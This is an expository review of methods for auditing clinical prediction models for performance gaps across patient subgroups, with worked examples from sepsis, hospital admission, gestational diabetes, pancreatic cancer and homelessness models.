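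6. Check which groups are missing and how many comparisons the researchers made. The table has no rows for sex or ethnicity.
7. Investigate the cause only after these checks, using weighted evaluation or a decomposition, and consider whether the recorded outcome is equally accurate in each group.

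## Searching for groups that nobody named in advance

An audit that checks sex, age and race separately can miss a gap that affects only certain combinations of these traits. Suppose four groups each have 100 sick patients, and a model detects the following shares of them.

| | Under 65 | 65 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Women | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Both sexes | 70% | 70% | 70% |

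Separate tables by sex and by age would show 70% in every row, although the model misses twice as many older men and younger women as other patients.

A model's accuracy may also vary with a patient's illnesses or care setting. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) tested a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. Its AUROC was 0.986 overall, but 0.93 for patients from nursing facilities and 0.81 for patients with both anaemia and a non-specific lung disease.

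Patients with missing data can also form a group. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) analysed Michigan surgery records in which 22% of Black patients and 15% of White patients had no score for perceived stress. If a model did badly for patients without that score, a comparison by race would show a smaller gap than a comparison of patients with and without it.

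According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, developers generally need to know the important groups beforehand to do the group analyses they submit to US regulators.

### Earlier searches and false alarms

Ten yes-or-no traits yield 200 groups defined by one or two traits, and 59,048 defined by any number of traits. Computer scientists therefore wrote programs to search them. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, lists several of these programs, including SliceFinder (2019), which looks for combinations of traits with high error, and SliceLine (2021), which speeds up the search with linear algebra.

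AFISP, the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues, finds the tenth of patients for whom the model's expected error is highest and then looks for simple rules that describe them, without trying every combination of characteristics. In 60,998 hospital stays, it found 13 groups, nine of which combine several characteristics. SliceFinder tried all 34,716 groups with up to two characteristics and reported 748, including all 13. Many of the 748 covered nearly the same patients. In simulated data, SliceFinder found a planted group 95% of the time and AFISP 83%.

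A search this large produces many more of the chance findings described in the previous section. Testing 34,716 groups at the 5% level would flag about 1,700 of them even if the model worked equally well for everyone. In the earlier example, where the true sensitivity was 0.60 in every group, the worst of ten groups appeared to have a sensitivity of 0.48. The worst of 1,000 groups would typically appear to have a sensitivity of about 0.35, but in new patients the same group's sensitivity would be about 0.60.

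Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, observed this effect in census and financial data. On five datasets, a simple search for the groups with the lowest AUROC returned groups of 22 to 29 people on average, close to the allowed minimum of 20. Only one of the 25 top groups passed a significance test on separate data. In one census dataset, the top five groups had an AUROC 0.92 below the overall figure. A group of 27 people may include only one whose outcome differs from the rest, and a single bad prediction then brings the AUROC to zero. When the researchers favored larger and more balanced groups and kept only those that passed the test, the top five averaged 6,492 people and a gap of 0.06.

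Their test compares each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and base rate, so neither a small sample nor an unusual base rate can by itself make a group look exceptional. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, also recommend finding the groups in one part of the data and measuring performance in another, because estimates from the data used for the search are likely to be biased.

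### A tree that splits patients by calibration error

In August 2026, Neher and Wolfson published the "unfairness tree", a method that repeatedly splits patients into two groups with different calibration errors. It needs each patient's predicted risk, outcome and treatment, and a list of characteristics. These characteristics don't have to be inputs to the prediction model.

1. Take one characteristic, such as age, and sort the patients by it. Moving from the youngest to the oldest, add up the share of all observed deaths and the share of all predicted deaths. Record the largest difference between the two running totals.
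2. Shuffle the patients' outcomes and predictions 500 times, keeping each outcome with its prediction, and repeat the calculation. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one.
3. Do the same for every other characteristic and choose the one with the smallest p-value. Stop if that p-value is not significant after a Bonferroni correction.
4. Split the patients at the value of the chosen characteristic where the difference is largest.
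5. Repeat the procedure within each new group, up to five levels deep.

Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths, 50 of them in patients under 70. If 100 patients die but only 30 of them are under 70, the difference at age 70 is 20 percentage points. With 17 characteristics, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.3%, so a characteristic qualifies only if at most one of the 500 shuffles produces a difference at least as large as the real one.

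The test compares shares, so it does not detect an error that is proportionally the same for every patient. A model that underestimated all risks by a tenth would pass. An auditor therefore needs a separate check of overall calibration.

Neher and Wolfson tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the model's errors. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in a case where the model overestimated risk for patients with either of two traits, and most for those with both.

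| Error in the model | Tree makes at least one split | Tree finds a responsible trait | Tree finds the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | – | – |
| Small | 11% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 36% | 25% | 2.4% |
| Large | 94% | 92% | 29% |

False alarms stayed close to the intended 5%. Combinations of traits, the main reason for using such a method, were the hardest to find. Even with the "large" error, which turns a true risk of 30% into a prediction of 41% for patients with both traits, the tree usually missed the combination. Larger samples improved the results. The 5% rate applies only to a model without errors. Once a tree has made a justified split, the correction limits false alarms at each further split but not across the whole tree.

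The researchers then used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks that ran from 1990 to 1993. They fitted six models to predict death within 30 days on a fifth of the 30,510 patients they included, searched for groups in three fifths, and kept the last fifth for checking. The trial assigned the drugs at random, so doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment could not distort the calibration estimates.

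The six models had similar AUROCs, from 0.78 to 0.82, but the trees found calibration errors in all of them. One model underestimated risk in 5,013 patients outside the United States who had chest pain for more than an hour and no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overestimated risk in 5,993 US patients with less dangerous heart attacks. These two groups make up 60% of the patients in the search, so the tree found a broad difference between US and other patients rather than a small hidden group.

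The groups' errors in the search data correlated strongly with their errors in the held-out patients, especially when the researchers left out groups of fewer than 50 patients. But the errors could still have shrunk. If errors of 10%, 20% and 30% in the search data had fallen to 5%, 10% and 15% in the held-out patients, the correlation would be perfect. The held-out patients also came from the same trial, so the result does not show that the groups would reappear in another hospital or decade. Neher and Wolfson describe the error estimates as exploratory.

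### Clustering chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for groups without a list of patient characteristics. They trained a model to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on 178,684 chest X-rays from a collection of 223,228. The model makes a diagnosis from images rather than a prediction from health records, but the same search could run on records converted into numerical summaries.

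For each image, the method uses the model's prediction and a numerical summary from CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and text from outside medicine. A clustering algorithm sorts similar images into 15 groups, a number the researchers chose. They formed the groups on 22,263 images and measured performance on another 22,281, comparing each group with all other images and applying a Bonferroni correction. The performance gaps therefore do not come from searching and measuring on the same data, although all the images belong to one collection.

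*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) tested whether its search could find a known problem by adding two artificial marks, a hospital tag and vertical lines, mostly to training images with cardiomegaly. The search separated all four combinations of marks without information about either mark. An audit based only on the lines missed the larger performance gap that the tag caused. The search also found a group that matched none of the planted ones, perhaps because the original images contained unknown differences.

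On the unaltered images, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 conventional groups based on recorded information such as sex, age, race and X-ray type. The table shows five of the new groups.

| Group | What distinguishes it | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | – | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
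| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, pacemakers, X-ray taken from behind | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A4 | Support devices such as tubes, otherwise unexplained | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| A14 | Support devices such as tubes, otherwise unexplained | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

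### Gaps that the selection creates

Group A5 has the lowest accuracy, but its figures are largely a result of how the search works. The algorithm clusters images partly by the model's prediction, and A5 consists almost entirely of positive predictions. In such a group, any model has a sensitivity near 100% and a specificity near zero, and its accuracy roughly equals its PPV.

The figures for A5 imply that about 61% of its patients have cardiomegaly and that about 61% of its positive predictions are correct. The rounded results for the whole test set imply that between about 50% and 65% of positive predictions are correct, so a positive prediction in A5 is about as reliable as any other. A5 was the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other images. Its AUROC is low partly because its images have similar scores, as in group D earlier.

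Selecting patients by outcome has a similar effect. In the earlier diagnostic example, the corrected model was well calibrated in group A, yet its predictions for patients with the disease averaged 54%. A search that could use the outcome to form groups would make the model appear to underestimate these patients' risk by 46 percentage points. Bissoto and colleagues based their clustering method on one that used the true diagnosis, but they removed the diagnosis from their version.

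The same problem can arise less visibly when groups are defined by a consequence of the outcome. Several of the 13 groups that Subbaswamy and colleagues found are defined by sepsis or acute respiratory failure, and their model predicts death and unplanned intensive care. If staff recorded these diagnoses after a patient had begun to deteriorate, membership in these groups partly depends on the outcome. Auditors can avoid this by defining groups only with information recorded before the prediction.

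### Different patients or a failing model

Bissoto and colleagues argue that differences in base rate cannot fully explain the gaps they found, because sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not depend on the base rate. That is true under label shift. In other cases, sensitivity can differ between groups even when every predicted risk is correct, as in the earlier heart-attack example. The sensitivity of 0.10 in A0 might mean that the model misses enlarged hearts in heavier men, or that their cases are milder and correctly receive scores below the threshold. Comparing predicted and observed rates within the group would help distinguish these explanations, but Bissoto and colleagues did not measure calibration.

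The unfairness tree avoids this problem when it searches for calibration errors, because it doesn't split off a group with a high base rate if the group's predicted risks are correspondingly high. The problem returns when the tree searches for differences in sensitivity or PPV. In the heart-attack data, it repeatedly split on age, blood pressure and Killip class, a measure of heart failure, in those searches. Age and Killip class alone predict death with an AUROC of 0.78, so even a perfect model would flag more of the deaths among older and sicker patients.

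Another way to separate the two explanations is to compare similar patients. Ladhania and colleagues studied a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. Its AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, and the outcome was more common among Black patients (26% against 20%). The researchers matched each Black patient with the one or two most similar White patients, whose AUROC was 0.88 or 0.89. Matching removed roughly a third to a half of the gap. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but the matched samples were much smaller.

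Matching on the traits that define a group, as a search does, is impossible because nobody outside the group shares all of them.

Retraining showed more directly that a poor fit had caused part of the gap. When Subbaswamy and colleagues added training data from patients with anaemia and lung disease, the model's AUROC for this group rose to about the level of many of the other 12 groups. It was still below the overall 0.986, perhaps because these patients are harder to rank.

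### Whether clinicians can interpret the groups

A tree describes each group with a rule that a clinician can read, though most of the groups in the heart-attack data combine three or more characteristics. The clusters of X-rays have no such rule, so Bissoto and colleagues described them afterwards by checking which recorded characteristics were unusually common in each. Seven of the 15 descriptions include the word "unknown". Groups A4 and A14 have the same description, but sensitivity differs by 24 percentage points between them.

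The descriptions also depend on the tool that summarises the images. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, the gaps stayed about the same size, but the groups changed. Four groups were now linked to lung disease, compared with none before, and the link with body mass index disappeared.

Neither of the 2026 studies asked clinicians to judge whether the groups made medical sense. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients to a specialist if they belong to a group for which the model performs poorly, even when nobody can explain the group, since the program can assign a new image to its group automatically. For A5, specialists would review nearly every positive prediction, although about three in five of those predictions are correct.

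No search can find a group that is missing from its data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that fails for patients with HIV. If the evaluation records contain few or no such patients, AFISP will not report the failure.

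## Audits of patient groups within one record system

In the simplest audits, researchers train a model on part of one hospital's or health service's records, test it on the rest and calculate its performance for each group. Equipment and recording habits are the same in training and testing, so a gap between groups does not come from a change of setting.

### Emergency admission in Boston

In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) used 376,211 visits to the emergency department of a large Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. Their models predict at triage whether a visit will end in admission. The inputs include age, sex, vital signs, urgency, mode of arrival and the words describing the patient's main complaint. The researchers trained one neural network without race and one with it, and tested both on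 the same 112,864 visits.

| Group | Test visits | Admission rate | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66,200 | 43% | 65% | 65% | 83% | 82% |
| Black | 25,073 | 28% | 54% | 43% | 89% | 93% |
| Hispanic | 9,419 | 25% | 49% | 39% | 90% | 94% |
| Other | 7,207 | 30% | 58% | 55% | 90% | 92% |
| Asian | 4,965 | 31% | 58% | 54% | 90% | 91% |

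The study reports no confidence intervals for these figures. The formula for the precision of sensitivity gives about ±0.6 percentage points for White patients, ±1.2 for Black patients and ±2 for Hispanic patients. Repeat visits by the same people would widen these intervals somewhat, but chance cannot explain gaps of 11 and 16 points.

Sensitivity roughly follows the admission rate rather than group size. Asian patients are the smallest group, yet sensitivity is higher for them than for Black patients, who made five times as many visits. As earlier examples showed, a model with correct predictions could produce the same pattern.

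The model without race was more accurate for Hispanic patients (80%) than for White patients (75%). But a rule that predicted no admission for anyone would be right for 75% of Hispanic patients and 56% of White patients, so the model improves on that rule by only 5 percentage points for Hispanic patients, compared with 19 for White patients.

### How race as an input changes who is flagged

Adding race left overall accuracy at 76.8% and barely changed the AUROC (0.838 without race, 0.839 with it), but it changed which patients the model flagged. The following figures combine the published sensitivities and specificities with the admission counts.

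| Group | Share flagged without race | Share flagged with race | PPV without race | PPV with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38% | 39% | 74% | 74% |
| Black | 23% | 17% | 65% | 71% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 14% | 62% | 69% |

A model without race as an input learns an average over the groups in its training data. Doctors at this hospital admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often than White patients with similar triage records, so the average was too high for Black and Hispanic patients and too low for White patients. Adding race raised the average prediction by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. Weighted by group size, the changes in all five groups almost cancel out.

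The amount by which adding race changes a model's predictions also depends on the mix of groups in the training data. Licoppe and colleagues copied visits from the smaller groups at random until every group was as large as the White group, then retrained the models with and without race. This moved the average admission rate in the training data closer to the rates of the groups with fewer admissions. Adding race therefore raised the predictions for White patients by more than before (3.2 points) and lowered those for Black and Hispanic patients by less (1.5 and 3.0 points). When they shuffled the race labels among patients, the average change in each group was between −0.3 and 0.8 points.

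In the original data, the model with race flagged about 1,500 fewer visits by Black patients than the model without race. About 735 of these visits ended in admission and about 775 did not. Accuracy hardly changed because these were borderline cases at the usual default threshold of 50%, about as likely to end in admission as not. A hospital that removed race from the model would regain both the 735 correct flags and the 775 false ones.

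### Arguments for and against race as an input

Supporters of including race can point to accuracy within each group. In Boston, the PPVs of the three largest groups were closer together when the model included race, so flagged patients in each of these groups had nearly the same chance of having the predicted outcome.

Leaving race out of a model can also lead it to underestimate risk in a minority group with a higher base rate. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, report a possible example from Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health system with 4.9 million members. Their model has five inputs, none of them race, and its calibration was poorest for Black patients, who had the highest rate of pancreatic cancer. The researchers think the model underestimates these patients' risk, which could reduce their chance of further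 tests. The safeguards they recommend include recalibrating the model for each group, which also requires using race, though at a later step.

Licoppe and colleagues argue against using race as a predictor because it stands in for factors that clinical models rarely include, such as insurance, income, housing and the ability to take time off work. A model trained on past admissions also learns from past decisions. If doctors admitted Black patients less often than equally ill White patients, a model that included race would repeat that pattern and look more accurate as a result. They suggest that race may be better suited to auditing models than to making predictions, and they call for better data on social factors.

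In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) advise developers to consider race as an input because racism affects health outcomes, but not to conclude that race itself is the cause.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the recorded outcome measures patients' medical need. A diagnosis of pancreatic cancer depends less on a doctor's discretion than a hospital admission does, so the case for using race is stronger for the cancer model. The lower admission rate of Black patients in Boston is harder to interpret because the records do not show whether the doctor or the patient made the decision about admission, and the insurance information is incomplete.

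The benefit of including race can also be small. In the model by Harris and colleagues for people who use cocaine or methamphetamine, Black patients had 1.11 times the odds of a cardiovascular event, but the interval of 0.97 to 1.27 is compatible with no difference. For a 45-year-old smoker who uses only cocaine and has a systolic blood pressure of 130, the simplified version of the model gives a three-year risk of 27.7% if the person is Black and 25.2% otherwise.

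Racial categories in records are also crude. The Boston researchers reduced 33 recorded entries to five groups, mostly by taking the first word of each entry. This treats Hispanic ethnicity as a race and loses information about people of more than one race.

### Gestational diabetes in Dublin

Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of machine learning models for early prediction of gestational diabetes*, used data from 27,561 pregnancies at the Coombe Hospital in Dublin to predict which women would develop diabetes during pregnancy, as happened in 11.6% of cases. The inputs came from the first antenatal visit and included ethnicity, age, body mass index, family history and any earlier gestational diabetes. A logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.819 (95% confidence interval 0.811 to 0.827), and more complex methods did no better.

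The published AUROCs by ethnicity are averages over several models. The last column of the table gives the approximate interval for a single model with the same AUROC, tested on all of the group's pregnancies.

| Group | Pregnancies | Base rate | Average AUROC | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 24,180 | 10.0% | 0.84 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Southeast Asian | 1,360 | 33.9% | 0.76 | 0.73–0.78 |
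| Other | 824 | 13.7% | 0.90 | 0.86–0.94 |
| Black African | 554 | 14.3% | 0.77 | 0.71–0.84 |
| Asian | 489 | 21.7% | 0.76 | 0.70–0.81 |
| Middle Eastern | 154 | 13.6% | 0.83 | 0.72–0.94 |

Germaine and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the gaps between Caucasian women and Black African, Asian and Southeast Asian women. Their test treats the results of different models as repeated measurements, but all the models used the same hospital's patients. The small p-values therefore show that the gaps are consistent across models, but not that they would reappear in other women. There were only about 79 cases among Black African women, so the true gap for them could be close to zero. The gaps for Asian and Southeast Asian women are unlikely to be due to chance.

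Group size does not explain the pattern well. Southeast Asian women are the largest minority group and have the lowest AUROC, while the smaller "Other" group has the highest. Size did matter for a separate model that Germaine and colleagues trained on 4,005 pregnancies of women with an earlier pregnancy in the records. They calculated an effective sample size for each prediction, roughly the number of similar patients it is based on. In this model, it was below 30 for all Middle Eastern women, 30% of Black African women and 25% of Asian women, whereas in the main model it was not below 30 for anyone.

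The higher base rate among Southeast Asian women cannot alone explain their lower AUROC, because AUROC would be equal if the groups differed only in base rate (label shift). The inputs must also separate women with and without the condition less well in this group. The model may still be just as useful for them. If its predictions are calibrated, the formula linking AUROC to the spread of risk implies that two randomly chosen Southeast Asian women differ in risk by 23 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for two Caucasian women. Checking calibration in each group would test that assumption.

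Some recorded outcomes are probably wrong because the hospital does not test every woman for gestational diabetes. The pattern may also not hold elsewhere. Germaine and colleagues cite models from California that performed well for Hispanic women but tended to do worse for Caucasian women.

### Pancreatic cancer in two health systems

Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, trained a model on US veterans' diagnoses and prescriptions in chronological order. For predicting cancers within 36 months, its AUROC was 0.85 for White patients and 0.82 for Black patients. The table shows the results for cancers within 12 months, for which the researchers published intervals, and the total number of cancers in the evaluation data.

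| Group | Patients | Cancers | Cancers per 100,000 | AUROC, 12 months | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 553,383 | 839 | 152 | 0.901 | 0.897–0.904 |
| Black | 114,733 | 221 | 193 | 0.870 | 0.860–0.880 |
| Men | 846,468 | 1,255 | 148 | 0.892 | 0.888–0.896 |
| Women | 141,224 | 45 | 32 | 0.900 | 0.883–0.913 |

The published intervals look too narrow, possibly because the researchers counted several points in the same patient's history as separate cases. With 221 cancers, the interval for Black patients should be about ±0.03, three times as wide as the one in the table. With the wider intervals, the gap between White and Black patients is between about 0 and 0.06.

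Zheng and colleagues report a 36-month AUROC of 0.86 for men and 0.822 for all patients. Men account for 97% of the cancers, so the two figures should be nearly equal. They probably come from different versions of the model.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gaps to the larger number of White patients and men in the data. The results for women do not fit this explanation. The development data included 505 women with pancreatic cancer, compared with 3,038 Black patients, yet the AUROC was no lower for women than for men. Women did have a lower standardised incidence ratio, which compares the number of cancers among the 1,000 highest-scoring patients with the number expected from age and sex. That ratio is very uncertain because the whole evaluation included only 45 cancers among women.

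The Kaiser model showed no such gap in ranking. Chen and colleagues tested it on 350,677 patients, 253 of whom developed pancreatic cancer within 18 months. The C-index, a version of the AUROC for studies that follow patients over time, was higher for Black patients than for White patients with each of three methods of filling in missing values (0.87 against 0.84 with the best method). There were too few cancers, about 36 among Black patients and 115 among White patients, to show a real advantage for either group.

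The Kaiser study also shows that the choice of threshold can hide poor calibration. Chen and colleagues flagged the top 1% of patients within each racial group and found a sensitivity of 25% for Black patients and 24% for White patients. If the health system instead flagged the top 1% of all its patients, it would leave out some Black patients because the model underestimated their risk.

### Audits with small gaps

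Black patients made up 59% of the people in the study by Harris and colleagues, so the usual concern about a small minority group does not apply. AUROCs were similar for Black and White patients. The average calibration error was 1.5 percentage points for Black patients and between 0.8 and 1.2 points for White patients, for men and for women. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers did not correct them for overfitting as they did the overall results.

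Whether an audit finds a gap can depend on the measure. Gupta and colleagues audited a model that UC Davis Health uses to offer extra support to patients at risk of emergency visits or unplanned hospital stays. The table shows the results for unplanned hospital stays at the threshold in use, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Group | Patients | Base rate | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
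| White | 68,061 | 4.4% | 0.78 (0.77–0.79) | 39% (38–41) | 20% (19–21) |
| Hispanic | 15,806 | 4.9% | 0.76 (0.74–0.78) | 35% (32–39) | 25% (23–28) |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 15,172 | 3.6% | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 30% (26–34) | 21% (18–23) |
| Black | 6,207 | 8.9% | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) | 51% (47–55) | 34% (30–37) |

AUROCs are almost the same across groups, but sensitivity ranges from 30% to 51%. Sensitivity makes the model look best for Black patients, but calibration suggests the reverse, because they had more hospital stays than White patients with the same score. The developers trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, so it overestimates everyone's risk, though less for Black patients.

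Results by neighbourhood show the same pattern. In the quarter of patients from the least healthy neighbourhoods, the base rate was 6.9% and sensitivity was 46%. In the quarter from the healthiest, the base rate was 3.0% and sensitivity was 27%. The AUROC was 0.77 in both groups.

Small test sets can also hide a gap. In *EHR2Path*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2025) built a model that simulates a hospital stay hour by hour, using records from the same Boston hospital as the admission study. They ran 500 simulations for each task. The version that combines recent records with a summary of the patient's history predicted admission from the emergency department with 68% accuracy (95% confidence interval 64% to 72%). If half of the 500 patients were women, the interval for the difference between the sexes would be about ±8 percentage points. A comparison by sex could therefore find no significant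 difference even if the true gap were 5 points.

### Homelessness among veterans

*Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (Pandey, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared three models for predicting which of 4,276,403 veterans would become homeless for the first time. Within 12 months, 1.19% did. The models were a random forest, which averages many decision trees; ModernBERT, a language model that classifies text; and Llama-3.1-8B, a small generative language model from 2024. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) over 12 months, and its last column is the sum of the two before it.

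| Model | All veterans | Gap between best and worst racial group | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.4% | 5.9 points | 5.1% | 11.0% |
| ModernBERT | 6.3% | 9.2 points | 4.2% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 5.6 points | 2.5% | 8.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest gap, but the random forest did better for the best group, the worst group and veterans overall. A health service that chose a model by the size of the gap would still pick Llama-3.1-8B.

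The ranking of the models is uncertain, partly because AUPRC depends on each group's base rate. Pandey and colleagues also tested the models on only 5% of the veterans, and the smallest racial groups had few cases. Over nine months, ModernBERT's AUPRC was 5.3% for Black veterans (95% confidence interval 4.8% to 6.1%) and 4.9% for White veterans (4.2% to 5.9%). For American Indian, Asian and Native Hawaiian veterans it ranged from about 2.5% to 6.3%, with intervals that reached about 15%. The best and worst results may therefore come from these small groups, and the 0.3-point difference between the gaps of Llama-3.1-8B and the random forest is weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

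### Why one record system cannot identify the cause

An audit within one system can show that a gap exists, how large it is and whom it affects at the hospital's own threshold. It is also a good way to compare two models, because both score the same patients. In Boston, sensitivity for Black patients fell from 54% to 43%, which must be due to the change of model because the visits were identical.

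The gap between Black and White patients is harder to explain because, at any one hospital, each group has only one base rate, case mix, size and quality of records, and the groups usually differ in all four.

Base rate and case mix are difficult to separate because one often produces the other. Black patients in Boston may have had a lower admission rate because they came with milder complaints, because doctors admitted them less often for the same complaint, or both. Their predicted risk of admission fell when the researchers added race to the model, which suggests that the complaint, vital signs and urgency recorded at triage do not explain the whole difference. But triage records leave out anything doctors discovered later in the visit.

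If a patient group is small, the estimate of the model's accuracy for that group is imprecise, and a confidence interval shows how imprecise. The model may also fit the group poorly because it was trained on too few of those patients. A confidence interval can't show this, so researchers have to change the training data to find out, as in a resampling test for postpartum depression models.

Poor records can affect both the predictions and the audit. About 30% of the veterans in the pancreatic cancer evaluation had no recorded race, so the comparison of Black and White patients leaves them out. Gupta and colleagues excluded 22% of patients because of missing values, but found no substantive differences between these patients and the rest.

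At Kaiser, only 40,300 of the 350,677 patients had values for all five inputs. Among the 1% of those patients with the highest predicted risk, 2.7% developed pancreatic cancer, compared with 1.2% to 2.1% when the researchers filled in missing values and included everyone. Chen and colleagues suggest that people with complete records see doctors more often and may be at higher risk. An audit restricted to complete records can therefore miss a gap that affects people who seldom see a doctor.

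## Validation of the same model across hospitals

Testing the same model at several hospitals covers a wider range of patients than testing it on a single record system, so researchers can check whether accuracy changes with the patients. But hospitals also differ in equipment, record-keeping and treatment, which can change accuracy too.

The most thoroughly tested example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems offers with its electronic health record. Every 15 minutes, it gives each adult in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100.

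### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, a logistic regression that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The company reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital admissions, 6.6% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33% and PPV was 12%. A later Michigan study found a similar AUROC (0.62) but a PPV of only 8% at the same threshold. Sepsis was less common in the later study (4.9%), which would by itself lower the PPV from 12% to about 9%.

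*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined these results with figures from nine other hospitals. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and chance explained less than 1% of the variation between hospitals.

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), a research letter by Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, covers more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022.

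| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is −0.80, but only −0.21 without hospitals A and B, so the evidence for a link comes largely from those two hospitals. According to *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the University of Michigan's summary of the letter, the model also did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

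### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. Hospitals can adjust the model to their own past records, which is called fine-tuning or localisation. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. They used the scores the model produced in real time after each system introduced it. To make the systems comparable, they set the threshold in each one at the score that gave 60% sensitivity.

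| | MetroHealth (Cleveland) | Emory (Atlanta) | Oregon Health & Science University | University of Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and stays | 103,818 | 54,420 | 36,211 | 32,642 |
| Sepsis rate | 2.2% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 35 | 37 | 29 | 14 |
| Specificity | 96% | 94% | 88% | 83% |
| PPV | 20% | 25% | 26% | 13% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 60% | 72% | 44% | 39% |
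| Median length of stay | 0.2 days | 0.2 days | 1.25 days | 0.9 days |
| Median number of predictions per patient | 11 | 16 | 83 | 93 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 20% | 10% | 15% | 30% |

The two systems with the lowest sepsis rates had the highest AUROCs, but the lowest AUROC was in Michigan, even though sepsis was most common in Oregon. Thresholds also do not transfer between systems. At Emory's threshold of 37, sensitivity in Michigan would have been below 60%.

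Version 1 continued to run in the background, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site, and the gap between the best and worst sites narrowed from 0.19 to 0.10. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that localisation is meant to address this kind of variation between sites. All four systems had fine-tuned version 2 before using it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning and how much from the new algorithm.

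### Why different sepsis rates alone cannot explain the pattern

If the four systems differed only by label shift, the model would have the same AUROC in all four, as van Amsterdam's result for diagnostic models implies. Fine-tuning would not change this, because the best ranking of patients does not depend on the base rate.

If only sepsis rates differed between sites, PPV would also follow a different pattern from the one observed. After the exclusions, sepsis rates ranged from 1.8% at MetroHealth to 6.4% in Oregon. If every site had Emory's sensitivity and specificity, PPV would be about 16% at MetroHealth, 30% in Michigan and 41% in Oregon. The actual figures were 20%, 13% and 26%. A smaller share of alerts were correct in Michigan than at MetroHealth, even though Michigan's sepsis rate was more than twice as high.

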